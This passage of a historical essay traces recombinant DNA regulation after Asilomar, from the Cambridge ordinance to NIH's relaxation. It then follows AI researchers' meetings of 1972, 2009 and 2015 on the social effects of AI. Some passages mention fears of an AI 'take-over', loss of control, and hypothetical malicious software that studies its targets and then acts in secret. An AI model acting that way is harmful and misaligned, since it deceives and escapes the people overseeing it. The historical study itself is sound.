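Britain wrote its own code. In July 1974, days after the call for a moratorium, it appointed an expert committee, which reported before the Asilomar meeting, so the British system derives only partly from Asilomar. A second working party reported in the summer of 1976. It asked for stricter physical barriers than NIH did but gave less detail about weakened organisms. A national board, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, would judge experiments case by case, and its members included scientists, other laboratory staff and representatives of the public. The European Science Foundation, an association of research councils and academies, preferred the British code. EMBO's committee compared the British code with the NIH guidelines and left each country to choose.

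### Cambridge makes its own law

The Asilomar statement gave no role to the towns around the laboratories, but in 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, claimed one. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, for which NIH had provided $500,000. The university advertised a public meeting about the building work in the classified pages of a local newspaper, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard scientists objected to the plan, including the biologist Ruth Hubbard and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had been quarrelling with Harvard for years, learned of the plan from a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix* and called a hearing, which took place on 23 June, the day NIH issued its guidelines.

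Vellucci wanted to know why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. After a second hearing, the city council halted recombinant DNA work in Cambridge. Scheffler (2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*) says the halt lasted three months, while Leber (2025, *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*) says six. The council also appointed a review board of nine residents, including clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and leaders of neighbourhood groups. The board questioned experts on both sides for five months.

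In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead, with more safeguards than NIH required. The council turned the board's advice into a city ordinance that made the NIH guidelines compulsory, banned P4 work and created a committee to oversee the universities' own biohazards committees. The ordinance relied on the city's power to protect public health, so it applied to everyone in Cambridge, whoever paid for the research. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, complained to MIT's provost that the ordinance forbade work that NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Harvard's biologists had to look for bench space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor or further away while they waited for their laboratory. By the time it was ready, NIH had relaxed its rules so far that Mark Ptashne, the biologist behind the project, could do his experiments in an ordinary laboratory.

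Leber argues that historians have exaggerated the Cambridge dispute. Charles Weiner, a historian at MIT, began recording interviews and public meetings on recombinant DNA in 1975, and the standard histories drew heavily on his collection. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote one of them, had sat on the review board. Leber is right that the ordinance mostly repeated the NIH guidelines, so its safety rules were hardly revolutionary. The ordinance mattered because of whom it could bind, which became clear when companies arrived.

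### Companies, Congress and the banks

NIH could punish an institution only by withholding money, so it could not punish companies it did not fund. Congress could have closed this gap. Senator Edward Kennedy took up the issue, and between 1976 and 1978 Congress debated more than a dozen bills to regulate the research nationally, but could not agree on one. Berg believed that politicians lost interest in a ban once they saw the commercial prospects.

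Companies seem to have followed the guidelines anyway. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) state in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that private firms complied voluntarily. Grace attributes their compliance largely to social pressure and reports that they were more careful than most universities, partly because they had more money to spend on safety.

Scheffler found a more practical motive in the records of the companies that settled around Boston. When Biogen sought an American site in 1980, an investor warned that the Cambridge rules would limit its work. But its scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard or MIT, and an executive noted that in Cambridge "the battle" was over while there was still "uncertainty in surrounding communities". The company's enquiry then revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its 1977 rules a year after passing them. Biogen helped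 write new ones. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to annual permit reviews because the city could then stop the work after the company had spent millions on a building. The council passed the revised ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one.

Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first chose a building in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules for such laboratories. About the plan, 200 residents came to a meeting. Ptashne, the firm's co-founder, offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. The city refused a permit and began to consider a complete ban, so the company gave up the site. It also met organised opposition in Boston, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

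Companies also had a financial reason to want local rules. A young biotechnology firm had no products and few assets that a bank could value, and a laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space. Banks and landlords therefore asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a firm had been through the city's approval process. The state's biotechnology association promoted the Cambridge ordinance as a model for other towns, and by 2024 ninety communities in the area had rules on recombinant DNA.

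The documents show that these firms valued settled rules, but not that the industry would have grown more slowly without such rules, since the main attraction was being near Harvard and MIT. California's industry also grew quickly, and companies there tried to avoid local regulation. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because its managers expected the public to demand rules elsewhere, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories outside Berkeley for a similar reason.

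### How NIH relaxed the rules

The Asilomar organisers had expected the rules to change as evidence came in, and the rules did change within three years. The first reason was that by 1977 specialists had come to broadly agree that it was safe to clone DNA in K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. That November, EMBO's committee called for much lighter precautions, above all for experiments with the DNA of viruses.

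It also had an argument about competition. French officials had drafted guidelines close to what EMBO wanted. They had also approved an experiment with DNA from adenovirus, a virus that infects people, in a P3 laboratory, while the United States required a P4 laboratory for the same work. John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, reported the committee's views at an NIH hearing in December 1977, and the *New York Times* wrote that Europeans were already doing studies that American rules still prevented.

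NIH and EMBO then brought virologists from seven countries to Ascot, in England, for three days in January 1978. The virologists concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. NIH put most of their recommendations into revised guidelines, which it released in December. The revision also suggested moving the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions, whereas participants at Asilomar had treated a hazard that nobody could measure as a reason for care.

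EMBO had also arranged a direct test, in which researchers joined the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, to other DNA and measured how well the combinations infected mouse cells. None was as infectious as the plain viral DNA, and most were much less so. The committee had these results at its meeting in February 1980, more than a year after NIH had relaxed its rules on the basis of expert judgement. The experts turned out to be right about polyoma. But the people who assessed the danger also wanted to do the research and feared falling behind foreign rivals, and it is impossible to tell from the records whether those motives influenced how they read the evidence.

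Over the following years, NIH exempted many experiments and left more of the review to local committees. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that NIH also extended the guidelines in some areas, and they now cover synthetic DNA.

### Was the danger real, and did the rules help?

Berg defends Asilomar mainly by pointing to the safety record of the research that followed. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, quoted in the blog post *Asilomar '75* (2008), he argued that scientists around the world had experimented on an enormous scale for 33 years without any reported harm to public health.

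The safety record is impressive, even though containment was not perfect. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge. The company's president was soon taking samples from the sewers and answering questions from city officials, but Biogen maintained that the bacteria were harmless and opened its new pilot plant the next year. The clean record could mean that the precautions worked or that there was never much danger, and spills without consequences favour the second explanation.

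Grace separates the question of whether the feared dangers existed from that of whether the scientists were right to worry, which Berg's defence treats as one. She finds wide agreement that the dangers did not exist, at least for accidents, but is less certain about the second question. Precautions against an unlikely disaster can be reasonable, so a harmless outcome does not prove that caution was a mistake. Scientists still disagree over whether their predecessors should have known better. Grace finds neither strong evidence of a near miss nor a strong argument for safety that people in 1975 ought to have seen, and she tentatively sides with the majority who thought the concern worth acting on.

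Her findings on the measures are mixed. Researchers observed the moratorium, the meeting produced recommendations, and laboratories widely followed the guidelines. But the weakened bacteria, in which the organisers had placed so much hope, proved hardier than their designers believed. There was no disaster to avert, and the experiments would probably have been just as harmless without Asilomar.

Grace therefore asks how the measures would have performed if the danger had been real. In the first case, the evidence looks the same but the organisms are much more harmful. Better containment would have helped, though how much depends on the harm. If dangerous bacteria escape about once a month and stricter procedures halve that rate, people suffer half as many outbreaks. That is a large gain if the bacteria cause a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, the same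 procedures delay the disaster by only about a month.

If the danger had looked much worse to the scientists, they could have moved many experiments to a stricter level, and they had already shown that they would put off a few altogether. Grace doubts that we can infer from this whether they would have given up most of the field. They wanted to continue their work and keep regulators out, and some believed on principle that nobody should restrict science. They also tended to think their own experiments were safer than other people's. Robert Pollack, whose telephone call to Berg had started the debate, admitted that he would probably have explained the danger away if it had affected his own research.

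Asilomar had some benefits whether or not the research was dangerous. It made biochemists learn to handle germs properly, which Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church both counted among its most important results. It also won the scientists public trust and spared them a federal law. Whether avoiding a law was good for everyone else depends on who should have been making the rules. But Baltimore thought that worry about engineered weapons had probably drawn attention away from natural germs, which remained more effective as weapons.

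Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, is more cautious about how much scientists have learned since. He describes the Asilomar approach as first containing the organisms, then using that safe space to find out how dangerous they are. He thinks the containment worked, but that it is still an open question whether the later research settled the issue of safety, because critics say many studies were too limited. His examples include the toxicity of genetically modified plants, so the doubt applies more to organisms released into the environment than to the laboratory bacteria that worried biologists in 1975.

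### Who chose the question

Other critics object to how decisions were made at Asilomar, and would do so even if every technical judgement there had been correct. Blue and Hogan review their arguments in a critique of the 2017 meeting on AI. Ben Hurlbut argues that the Asilomar model gets democracy wrong, because a society should decide together what it wants from a technology. In his account, the people who stood to gain from the research decided which risks counted and then how to deal with them, while the public could only wait to be told whether there was anything to worry about. Shobita Parthasarathy regards such meetings as missed opportunities to deal with social concerns early and democratically. Sheila Jasanoff and Hurlbut have proposed new global institutions to bring a wider range of views into such decisions.

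The historical record supports much of this. Brandt (2025) shows in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* that people had been arguing about the new biology for more than a decade before 1975, and about much more than laboratory accidents. Around 1960, the geneticist Hermann Muller was predicting that parents would choose their children's genes and that cloning would let society copy its most gifted members. Critics in West Germany were reminded of Nazi eugenics. Asilomar reduced this debate to laboratory safety. When members of the German public raised cloning and human genetic engineering again in the late 1970s and 1980s, molecular biologists complained that this was science fiction, although eminent scientists had been the first to promote such ideas.

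Krimsky argued that the Asilomar participants concentrated on experiments they wanted to do, and so ignored what companies or other users might do with the technique.

Berg and Baltimore replied that the meeting succeeded because its agenda was narrow. Experts could agree on which experiments might be hazardous and how to contain them, since evidence and technical skill could help answer both questions. The two accepted that the method would not work for subjects such as stem-cell research, where people disagree about values. Berg also denied that the meeting had been secretive, pointing out that many journalists had attended.

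The narrow agenda is a good explanation of how 150 people agreed in four days, but it does not answer Hurlbut's objection to experts deciding that the question was a technical one. It also did not prevent conflict for long. Fredrickson, the director of NIH during the dispute, wrote of "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" after the meeting, with fights in town halls, legislatures and courts.

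The Cambridge review board is a small test of both positions. Its members were not specialists, yet they learned the subject well enough to write rules that biologists could work under, which counts against the fear that a wider public would simply ban what it did not understand. Ordinary residents were now judging safety, but like the Asilomar participants, they set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside their task.

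### The anniversaries of 2000 and 2025

By 2000, many of the organisers of the 1975 meeting doubted that its model could be used again. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had spoken there, organised a 25th-anniversary meeting at Asilomar for scientists, philosophers, historians, ethicists and officials. Blue and Hogan report that the participants agreed the original format no longer suited the times. Opinions on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus. The disputes of the 1990s over genetically modified food had shown that promises of containment did not satisfy people whose objections were ethical or economic. The public also had reason to doubt scientists' impartiality because so many now had a financial stake in the results.

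The participants wanted future meetings to include more kinds of people, and organisers of later ones invited ethicists and lawyers. Berg helped arrange one in 2015 on editing the genes of human embryos. Critics said that the experts still ran these meetings and that the other guests mainly supported them.

About 300 people met at the same conference centre in February 2025 for the 50th anniversary. Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) describes an effort to make the gathering as diverse as possible, with many young researchers from around the world. Participants discussed mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which the immune system might fail to recognise. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the meeting, belonged to a group that had recently called for a moratorium on it.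 Other researchers were designing microbes to live outdoors, for example in concrete, where they would repair cracks. Containment cannot address the risks of these microbes because they are meant to be released.

Historians used the anniversary to look beyond the four days in 1975. Scheffler traced the rules through city councils and banks, Cassata and de Chadarevian traced them through European committees, and Brandt went back to the 1960s. Their work suggests that the meeting was more an influential stage in a longer process than the origin of biotechnology's rules. Rival laboratories, mayors and investors also took part in that process. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale judged the guidelines more warmly in his article with Casadevall, which calls them "a remarkable success story". But he told the reporter at the anniversary that researchers alone should not decide how science moves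 forward, and that he found it hard to imagine such a meeting happening again.

### Why people complied in 1975

Imperiale's main reason was the size of the field. In 1975 very few people did this kind of work, and the best known of them had signed the call for a moratorium. A biologist who went against the others would have had to face colleagues who knew exactly what was going on in the laboratory. Since then the tools have become cheap and widely available. Grace notes that Martin Rees, the British astronomer, also suspects that the small field made a voluntary consensus easier to reach.

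The second support was funding from a single source. NIH could make the advice binding on almost the whole profession in the United States by adding a condition to its grants. Funding does not fully explain compliance, because scientists had observed the moratorium for months before NIH had any such condition. Funding mattered more later, when the rules had to last for years and cover people who had played no part in Asilomar.

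The rules also let a committee work out the level of containment from facts stated in a research proposal, such as where the DNA came from, which bacterium would carry it and how large the cultures would be. Scientists could then study the risk without leaving containment. Guttinger shows why this matters by comparing it with the editing of human embryos. Researchers can find out how an edit affects a whole life only if someone is born with it and lives outside the laboratory.

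Finally, little commercial money was at stake yet, though more than is usually acknowledged. Stanford had applied for its patent before the meeting, and Boyer helped to found Genentech in 1976. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, soon broke the guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene, and sees little evidence in such races that the rules effectively controlled the technology. NIH's rules covered these university researchers, so the prospect of a valuable discovery could weaken compliance even where the funder had power. Berg concluded that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved.

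## AI researchers discuss their own responsibility, 1972 to 2009

In June 1972, two years before the biologists called for their moratorium, ten men met for five days at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, to discuss what intelligent machines might do to society. They listed serious dangers, then signed a statement that committed nobody to act on them. Historians of AI almost entirely overlooked the meeting until Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructed it from the papers of its funder and its organiser.

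### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Donald Michie, the organiser, had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park and then a geneticist. By 1972 he directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh University. He corresponded for almost two years with the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, which paid for the meeting and hosted it at its villa.

Most of the guests came from a small circle of universities and companies. John McCarthy, whose 1956 workshop gave artificial intelligence its name, attended as an expert speaker. Four others worked for IBM, Xerox or Mitsubishi Electric. The only participant from outside the field was a banker, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a full member. But she had no seat on the panel, and the villa's director, William Olson,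 counted her among the wives. Olson thought the group "badly needed" social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

Michie circulated papers in advance, mostly by people he knew. In one, the mathematician Jack Good speculated that an "ultraintelligent machine" might make the human race redundant. Another, by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was much gloomier. Michie relied most on a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had left Edinburgh and did not attend. Gregory argued that a technology's important effects often start where nobody is looking. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents fell ill. He also considered a machine judge, and concluded that measuring outcomes could not settle whether to have one, because the question was moral.

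Michie handed out a questionnaire on the first day of the meeting and again on the last. He asked when machines would approach adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over".

Cordell Green of Stanford wrote an outline of the discussion, which includes these dangers:

- people losing their freedom as they hand decisions over to machines;
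- people losing control of systems too complex for them to understand;
- automatic networks running cities without regard for human values;
- political "megalomaniacs", or a tyrannical majority, gaining better means to watch, persuade and coerce;
- "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

As one remedy, the group suggested that governments might control access to large databases, and a few months later Michie recommended procedures for auditing programs. But most of the proposals were for more research, such as work on programs that could understand other programs. The participants could not agree whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with machines into "mixed societies".

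### Why they decided to wait

The participants jointly concluded that computing and automation were already having important social consequences, but that machine intelligence would need more time to develop "to any significant degree". McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate". He expected AI itself to help, and wrote in his planned speech that it would let people understand the effects of different policies much better.

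In a 2016 book, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote that McCarthy had refused to join the meeting because he thought it was too soon to speculate. Powell corrects this using the Rockefeller Foundation's records, which list McCarthy, the best-known sceptic about such discussions, among the speakers.

Powell calls the claim of prematurity disingenuous and looks for financial and political motives behind it. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, was reviewing AI research for its British funders and wanted them to fund practical applications instead of robots. He submitted his report in 1972, and Michie knew before the meeting that it threatened his department. In April 1971 Michie had described the conference to the foundation entirely in terms of threats, including unemployment and military dangers, under the title "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker".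 By the time it took place, he had renamed it "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", and the participants' task included listing benefits. The new title could cover benefits as well as harms, but it no longer referred to researchers' responsibility for either.

The researchers' political motives differed. McCarthy trusted future machines to give objective answers to social problems, while Michie, a lifelong socialist, believed that science did more good than harm.

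The timing supports Powell's account of the money, though she writes only that Lighthill's report "might have influenced" Michie, and that showing how the motives combined needs further research. The group can hardly have thought it too early to speculate when its members had just drawn up a list of dangers, so "disingenuous" fits that claim. It fits less well the claim that it was too early to act, which they could sincerely have believed given how little the machines of 1972 could do.

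Michie tried to continue. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour warned him that the others showed "rather little support". He also tried to arrange a second conference on the Greek island of Spetses in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money or participants. He increasingly turned to people outside AI, including a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams.

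### Weizenbaum's case for refusing some work

Weizenbaum had come to the subject through ELIZA, the first chatbot, which he wrote in the mid-1960s to imitate a psychotherapist who mostly lets the patient talk. It searched for keywords in what the user typed and rearranged the sentence into a reply, so "I am X" could become "How long have you been X?", whatever X was. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, when his secretary tried it, she asked him to leave the room so that she could continue in private. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had worked with Weizenbaum, thought such programs could treat patients, an idea Weizenbaum found obscene.

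The article that Michie circulated, Weizenbaum's *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), was about larger systems. It began by contrasting them with Dendral, a program that contained more chemical knowledge than many chemists with doctorates had. Dendral was based on explicit theories, so anyone who doubted its answer could dispute the theory. But governments and armed forces relied on huge patchwork systems that teams of programmers had built over many years. By the time such a system came into use, most of the original programmers had left, and nobody understood all of it.

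Weizenbaum, who had in mind the target-selection systems of the Vietnam War, thought such systems made decisions by rules that nobody could state. Nobody could safely change the rules either, because almost any substantial change might stop the system working. He argued that a general could disagree with an adviser but had no basis for disputing "what the machine says", and so responsibility had "altogether evaporated".

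Weizenbaum wanted computer scientists to make modest claims, state the limits of their systems plainly and restrict the work they were willing to do. He gave the example of a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons on a single day in September 1971, and warned that a similar mistake in a military system could launch nuclear missiles. He called the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway thoroughly immoral.

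In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum moved from calling for restraint to calling for refusal. "There are certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", he wrote, whether or not they could. He put no upper limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He argued, as he explained in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), that a machine learns about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns.

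Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) sets out two tests for work that scientists should refuse. The first is whether the idea ought to disgust any civilised person, as with wiring an animal's brain to a computer. The second is whether the work has side effects that are irreversible and not entirely foreseeable. Weizenbaum thought speech recognition met the second test because he expected governments to use it to monitor private conversations. Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, quotes both tests but finds them weaker than the book's moral argument for limits on science, which he admires.

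Weizenbaum also applied his reasoning to biology. On 2 July 1976, nine days after NIH issued its guidelines, *Science* printed a letter in which he attacked recombinant DNA research. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, noted that the letter and the book had the same theme. Weizenbaum, a prominent AI researcher, had connected the two fields within eighteen months of the biologists' meeting. But he did not treat that meeting as a model. The biologists had asked how to continue safely, while Weizenbaum thought some research should stop without anyone having to justify stopping it.

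### What his colleagues answered

In his review, McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent". He argued that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomies also "cured" some mental disorders, and that patients who confided in a machine would come to see themselves as objects.

McCarthy's larger worry was about control of science. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) complained that a movement to assess new technologies was seeking "power of approval over scientific work", and that Weizenbaum was helping it. He argued that people who heard Colby's research called obscene would naturally ask how to prevent it. He mentioned proposals from "the Science for the People thugs", the same activist group that had sent the open letter to Asilomar. He also asked Weizenbaum how a poor graduate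 student could be sure of not committing an obscenity, and what his position was on recombinant DNA, since the biologists had apparently worried only that something infectious might escape.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum were closer on the practical question than they sounded. McCarthy had no particular program to defend and thought that work on a computer psychotherapist was premature until scientists understood the mind better, but he rejected a moral ban on trying to build one.

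Weizenbaum denied that he was imposing his own tests on others and asked only that scientists have the courage to refuse when an "inner voice" told them an act was wrong. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, pointed out that nobody can hear another person's conscience, so knowing that a colleague has consulted it is little comfort. He added that the test of unforeseeable side effects would rule out most worthwhile research on energy or transport, and that the public and its representatives could not make informed decisions about a line of work if scientists gave no reasons for stopping it. These objections are strong. A norm needs members of a group to recognise when somebody has broken it, and an inner voice gave them no way to do that.

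The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had voted against the Asilomar statement the year before, also reviewed the book. In *Weizenbaum book*, Lederberg (1976) granted that speech recognition might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but added that it might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. He did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations were dangerous. He suggested treating each complex program as an experiment and trusting it only after experience had validated it, however clever its designers believed they had been.

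Benjamin Kuipers, from Weizenbaum's university, wrote the most sympathetic reply. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"* (1976), he tried to restate the book's good points without its accusations. He agreed that a computer would make an unsuitable psychiatrist or judge because it would share too little culture with the people it dealt with, though he considered this a technical judgement and not a moral one. He also wanted it to be "emphatically clear that a human is responsible for any act of a machine".

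Buchanan's own remedy was for programs to show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, so that a competent manager could overrule them. Together, the reviewers proposed human responsibility, explanation and testing. They offered these as good sense for individual scientists and managers, with no means of enforcing them.

The quarrel continued after the book's publication. In September 1976, as Stanford prepared to issue three of the reviews together, Weizenbaum (1976) noted that Lederberg had revised his, apparently in part because of Weizenbaum's comments, while McCarthy seemed disinclined to change anything in his. Ten years later, McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986) still referred readers to his review.

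By then some computer scientists had formed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group that dated from the early 1980s and campaigned mainly against the military's growing reliance on computers. Weizenbaum made a similar appeal to the profession in a 1986 talk, "Not without us", which the blog post *Dear "Computer Professionals", this is for YOU* (2022) excerpts. He told his audience that the problems they really worked on were presented to them as "harmless, innocent, lovely fairy tales", and he blamed his field's habit of saying that computers understand, decide and make judgements. These critics mainly addressed the conscience of individual professionals. The next attempt to speak for AI researchers collectively came from their scientific society.

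### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the panel in 2008 as president of AAAI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. He was responding to alarm from outside the field. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularised the idea of a coming "singularity", when technology would transform human life beyond recognition. Others feared the "intelligence explosion" that Jack Good had described in the 1960s, in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor. Horvitz told the New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that he had felt the field would have to make some statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati".

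AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Boden, and names 19 who attended the meeting on 21–22 February 2009, though The New York Times gave the date as 25 February. They had already talked by email and telephone for several months. Unlike the biologists in 1975, they met in private, and some of them first discussed the meeting with the press that July.

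One of the panel's three subgroups, on "pace, concerns, control", considered the public's fears. In their interim report of August 2009, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and focusing on problems that people could act on sooner.

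The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the full range of a complex system's behaviour, to reduce surprises. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and its possible forms, to help estimate the likelihood and risks of each. These recommendations were hard to reconcile with the plan to reassure people, because if researchers had yet to define the event properly, they had a weak basis for announcing that it was improbable. The interim report contains no argument or count of opinions to support the panel's view.

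The subgroup on shorter-term challenges recommended research on four subjects:

- using AI to protect people's privacy;
- making machines better at explaining their reasoning, goals and uncertainties;
- handing control smoothly between a person and a machine;
- defending against criminals or hostile governments that might use AI.

On the last of these, members imagined malicious software that would study a person or organisation for a long time and then act in secret. They knew of no such case but thought it wise to start work on defences before one occurred.

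A subgroup on ethical and legal issues asked who would be liable when a system caused unforeseen harm while making or advising on high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment or a military target. It also discussed machines that appear to care about people but feel nothing, and recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

Weizenbaum had spent three decades on that last question, which was no longer hypothetical. Horvitz had recently demonstrated a system that asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother said her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." The New York Times reported that a physician praised this expression of sympathy, saying, "I have no time for that."

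The chairs wanted their report to be as crisp and readable as the biologists' statement of 1975. But they stressed the differences between the two cases, above all that their own field was under no comparable time pressure. Some panel members thought that any urgency came from non-experts, and cited a book and a forthcoming film about the singularity. The chairs still saw practical reasons for attention, because AI was entering everyday use and ready-made toolkits were giving developers outside research access to advanced methods.

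The New York Times reported that some AI research might take place in a high-security laboratory. This would have applied the biologists' 1975 idea of containment to software, but the interim report contains no such proposal. Paul Berg told the newspaper that scientists should involve the public early. He said that if they waited until the two sides had become entrenched, as had happened with genetically modified food, people would "talk right past each other".

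### Why neither meeting wrote rules

Michie wanted the 1972 gathering to open up a subject, and Horvitz had asked the 2009 panel to reflect and pick out topics for further study. The participants could have gone further, as the biologists had in 1973, but they saw no pressing reason to. In 1972 they believed that dangerous machines were a long way off. In 2009 most of them doubted that the worst dangers would ever arise, and Selman later described the mood as "no high urgency for immediate action".

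Berg's committee of biologists could also name two types of experiment to postpone, and the scientists doing them were the people most likely to fall ill. The group at Villa Serbelloni feared tyranny and loss of control, which no single experiment would cause and no laboratory could prevent by changing its methods.

Weizenbaum had named several candidates for a moratorium in AI, including speech recognition and computer psychotherapy. His colleagues rejected them because they disagreed about what was wrong with the work, and no measurement could settle whether a patient who confides in a machine has lost something. Berg and Baltimore later accepted that the method they had used at Asilomar did not suit such questions.

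The three groups also faced different outside pressures. The biologists faced the threat of outside regulation and a funder ready to attach rules to its grants. Michie's funders were asking what AI was good for, which gave him a reason to talk about benefits. The AAAI panel faced public anxiety, which it thought it could address with better information.

### Opinion shifts after 2009

In slides from about 2014, Selman reported that "a good fraction of AI researchers" had changed their view since 2009 and now thought progress was speeding up dramatically. He gave no survey figures, so this is one well-placed observer's impression.

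Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had built planning and reasoning methods that relied on something else to describe the machine's surroundings, and little could do so. In his view, even Stanley, a driverless car from 2005, had driven around "blind". Once perception started to work, researchers could connect it to all their existing methods. Perception had improved largely because of neural networks. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power to work. Many researchers had given up on them, and Selman conceded that the field had not predicted their success. Large companies were also investing in AI on a scale new to the field.

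The AAAI panel's two chairs drew different lessons from it. Horvitz concluded that many of its questions were too big for a single study, and he persuaded Stanford to host a programme in which a new panel would report every five years on AI's effects on people and society. He described the programme in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014). His list of topics included loss of control, but he expected the harm from delays in using AI, for instance in hospitals, to continue to outweigh such concerns. He also worried that public anxiety might slow or shut down valuable research.

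Selman took the prospect of human-level AI more seriously, but saw "no consensus on what should be done". He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the technologies inside them would be much harder, because face recognition already existed and driverless cars needed the same kind of autonomy. Physical barriers had dealt with much of the risk in the biologists' work, but he could point to no equivalent for AI.

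Selman preferred to build safeguards into the systems themselves. Researchers might prove mathematically that a system would stay within certain limits, or have a separate AI module monitor it as it ran. The second idea is close to the programs for understanding other programs that Michie's group had discussed at a 1972 meeting. Neither Selman's slides nor the panel's interim report mentions that meeting, so he and his colleagues probably came up with the idea independently.

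## From an open letter to the Asilomar AI Principles, 2015 to 2017

Horvitz and Selman, the chairs of the 2009 panel, helped organise the next large meeting on the future of AI. From 2 to 5 January 2015, about 80 people gathered in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to choose research topics that would make AI safer and more useful. The Future of Life Institute hosted the meeting. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the institute in 2014. Two years after the San Juan meeting, it held a second conference, at Asilomar, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI.

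### The Puerto Rico conference and its grants

Companies building AI helped run the 2015 meeting. The organising committee included Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, and the founders of its AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The organisers admitted no journalists, and participants needed permission to repeat one another's remarks.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) records a programme that covered economics, law, human-level AI and the intelligence explosion, which the 2009 panel had thought very unlikely. Selman spoke on the intelligence explosion alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, in a session on what people could do now to make a good outcome more likely. The session on law began with a puzzle about liability. If driverless cars halved the 32,000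 deaths on American roads each year, their makers could expect 16,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths and no thanks for the lives saved, presumably because the people saved would never know it.

Conn (2015), in *2015*, the institute's review of its year, reports that nearly every participant had signed an open letter by the end of the conference, calling for timely research to make AI more robust and beneficial. The signatories endorsed a detailed document of research priorities, which Conn describes as the conference's main product. Thousands more signed later, including the physicist Stephen Hawking. Conn also writes that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference. That may be true of the field as a whole, though small groups had discussed the subject in 1972 and 2009.

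The 2015 open letter required little sacrifice from its signatories, who asked for more research and did not give up any of their own. The biologists behind the 1974 letter, by contrast, had promised to postpone their own experiments.

As the conference closed, Musk announced a gift of $10 million to the institute for grants on AI safety. The institute received nearly 300 applications and on 1 July announced 37 winning teams, who would share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker. The Future of Life Institute (2015) listed Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, among the recipients, so the new subject had support at the top of the field's scientific society.

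### The letter against autonomous weapons

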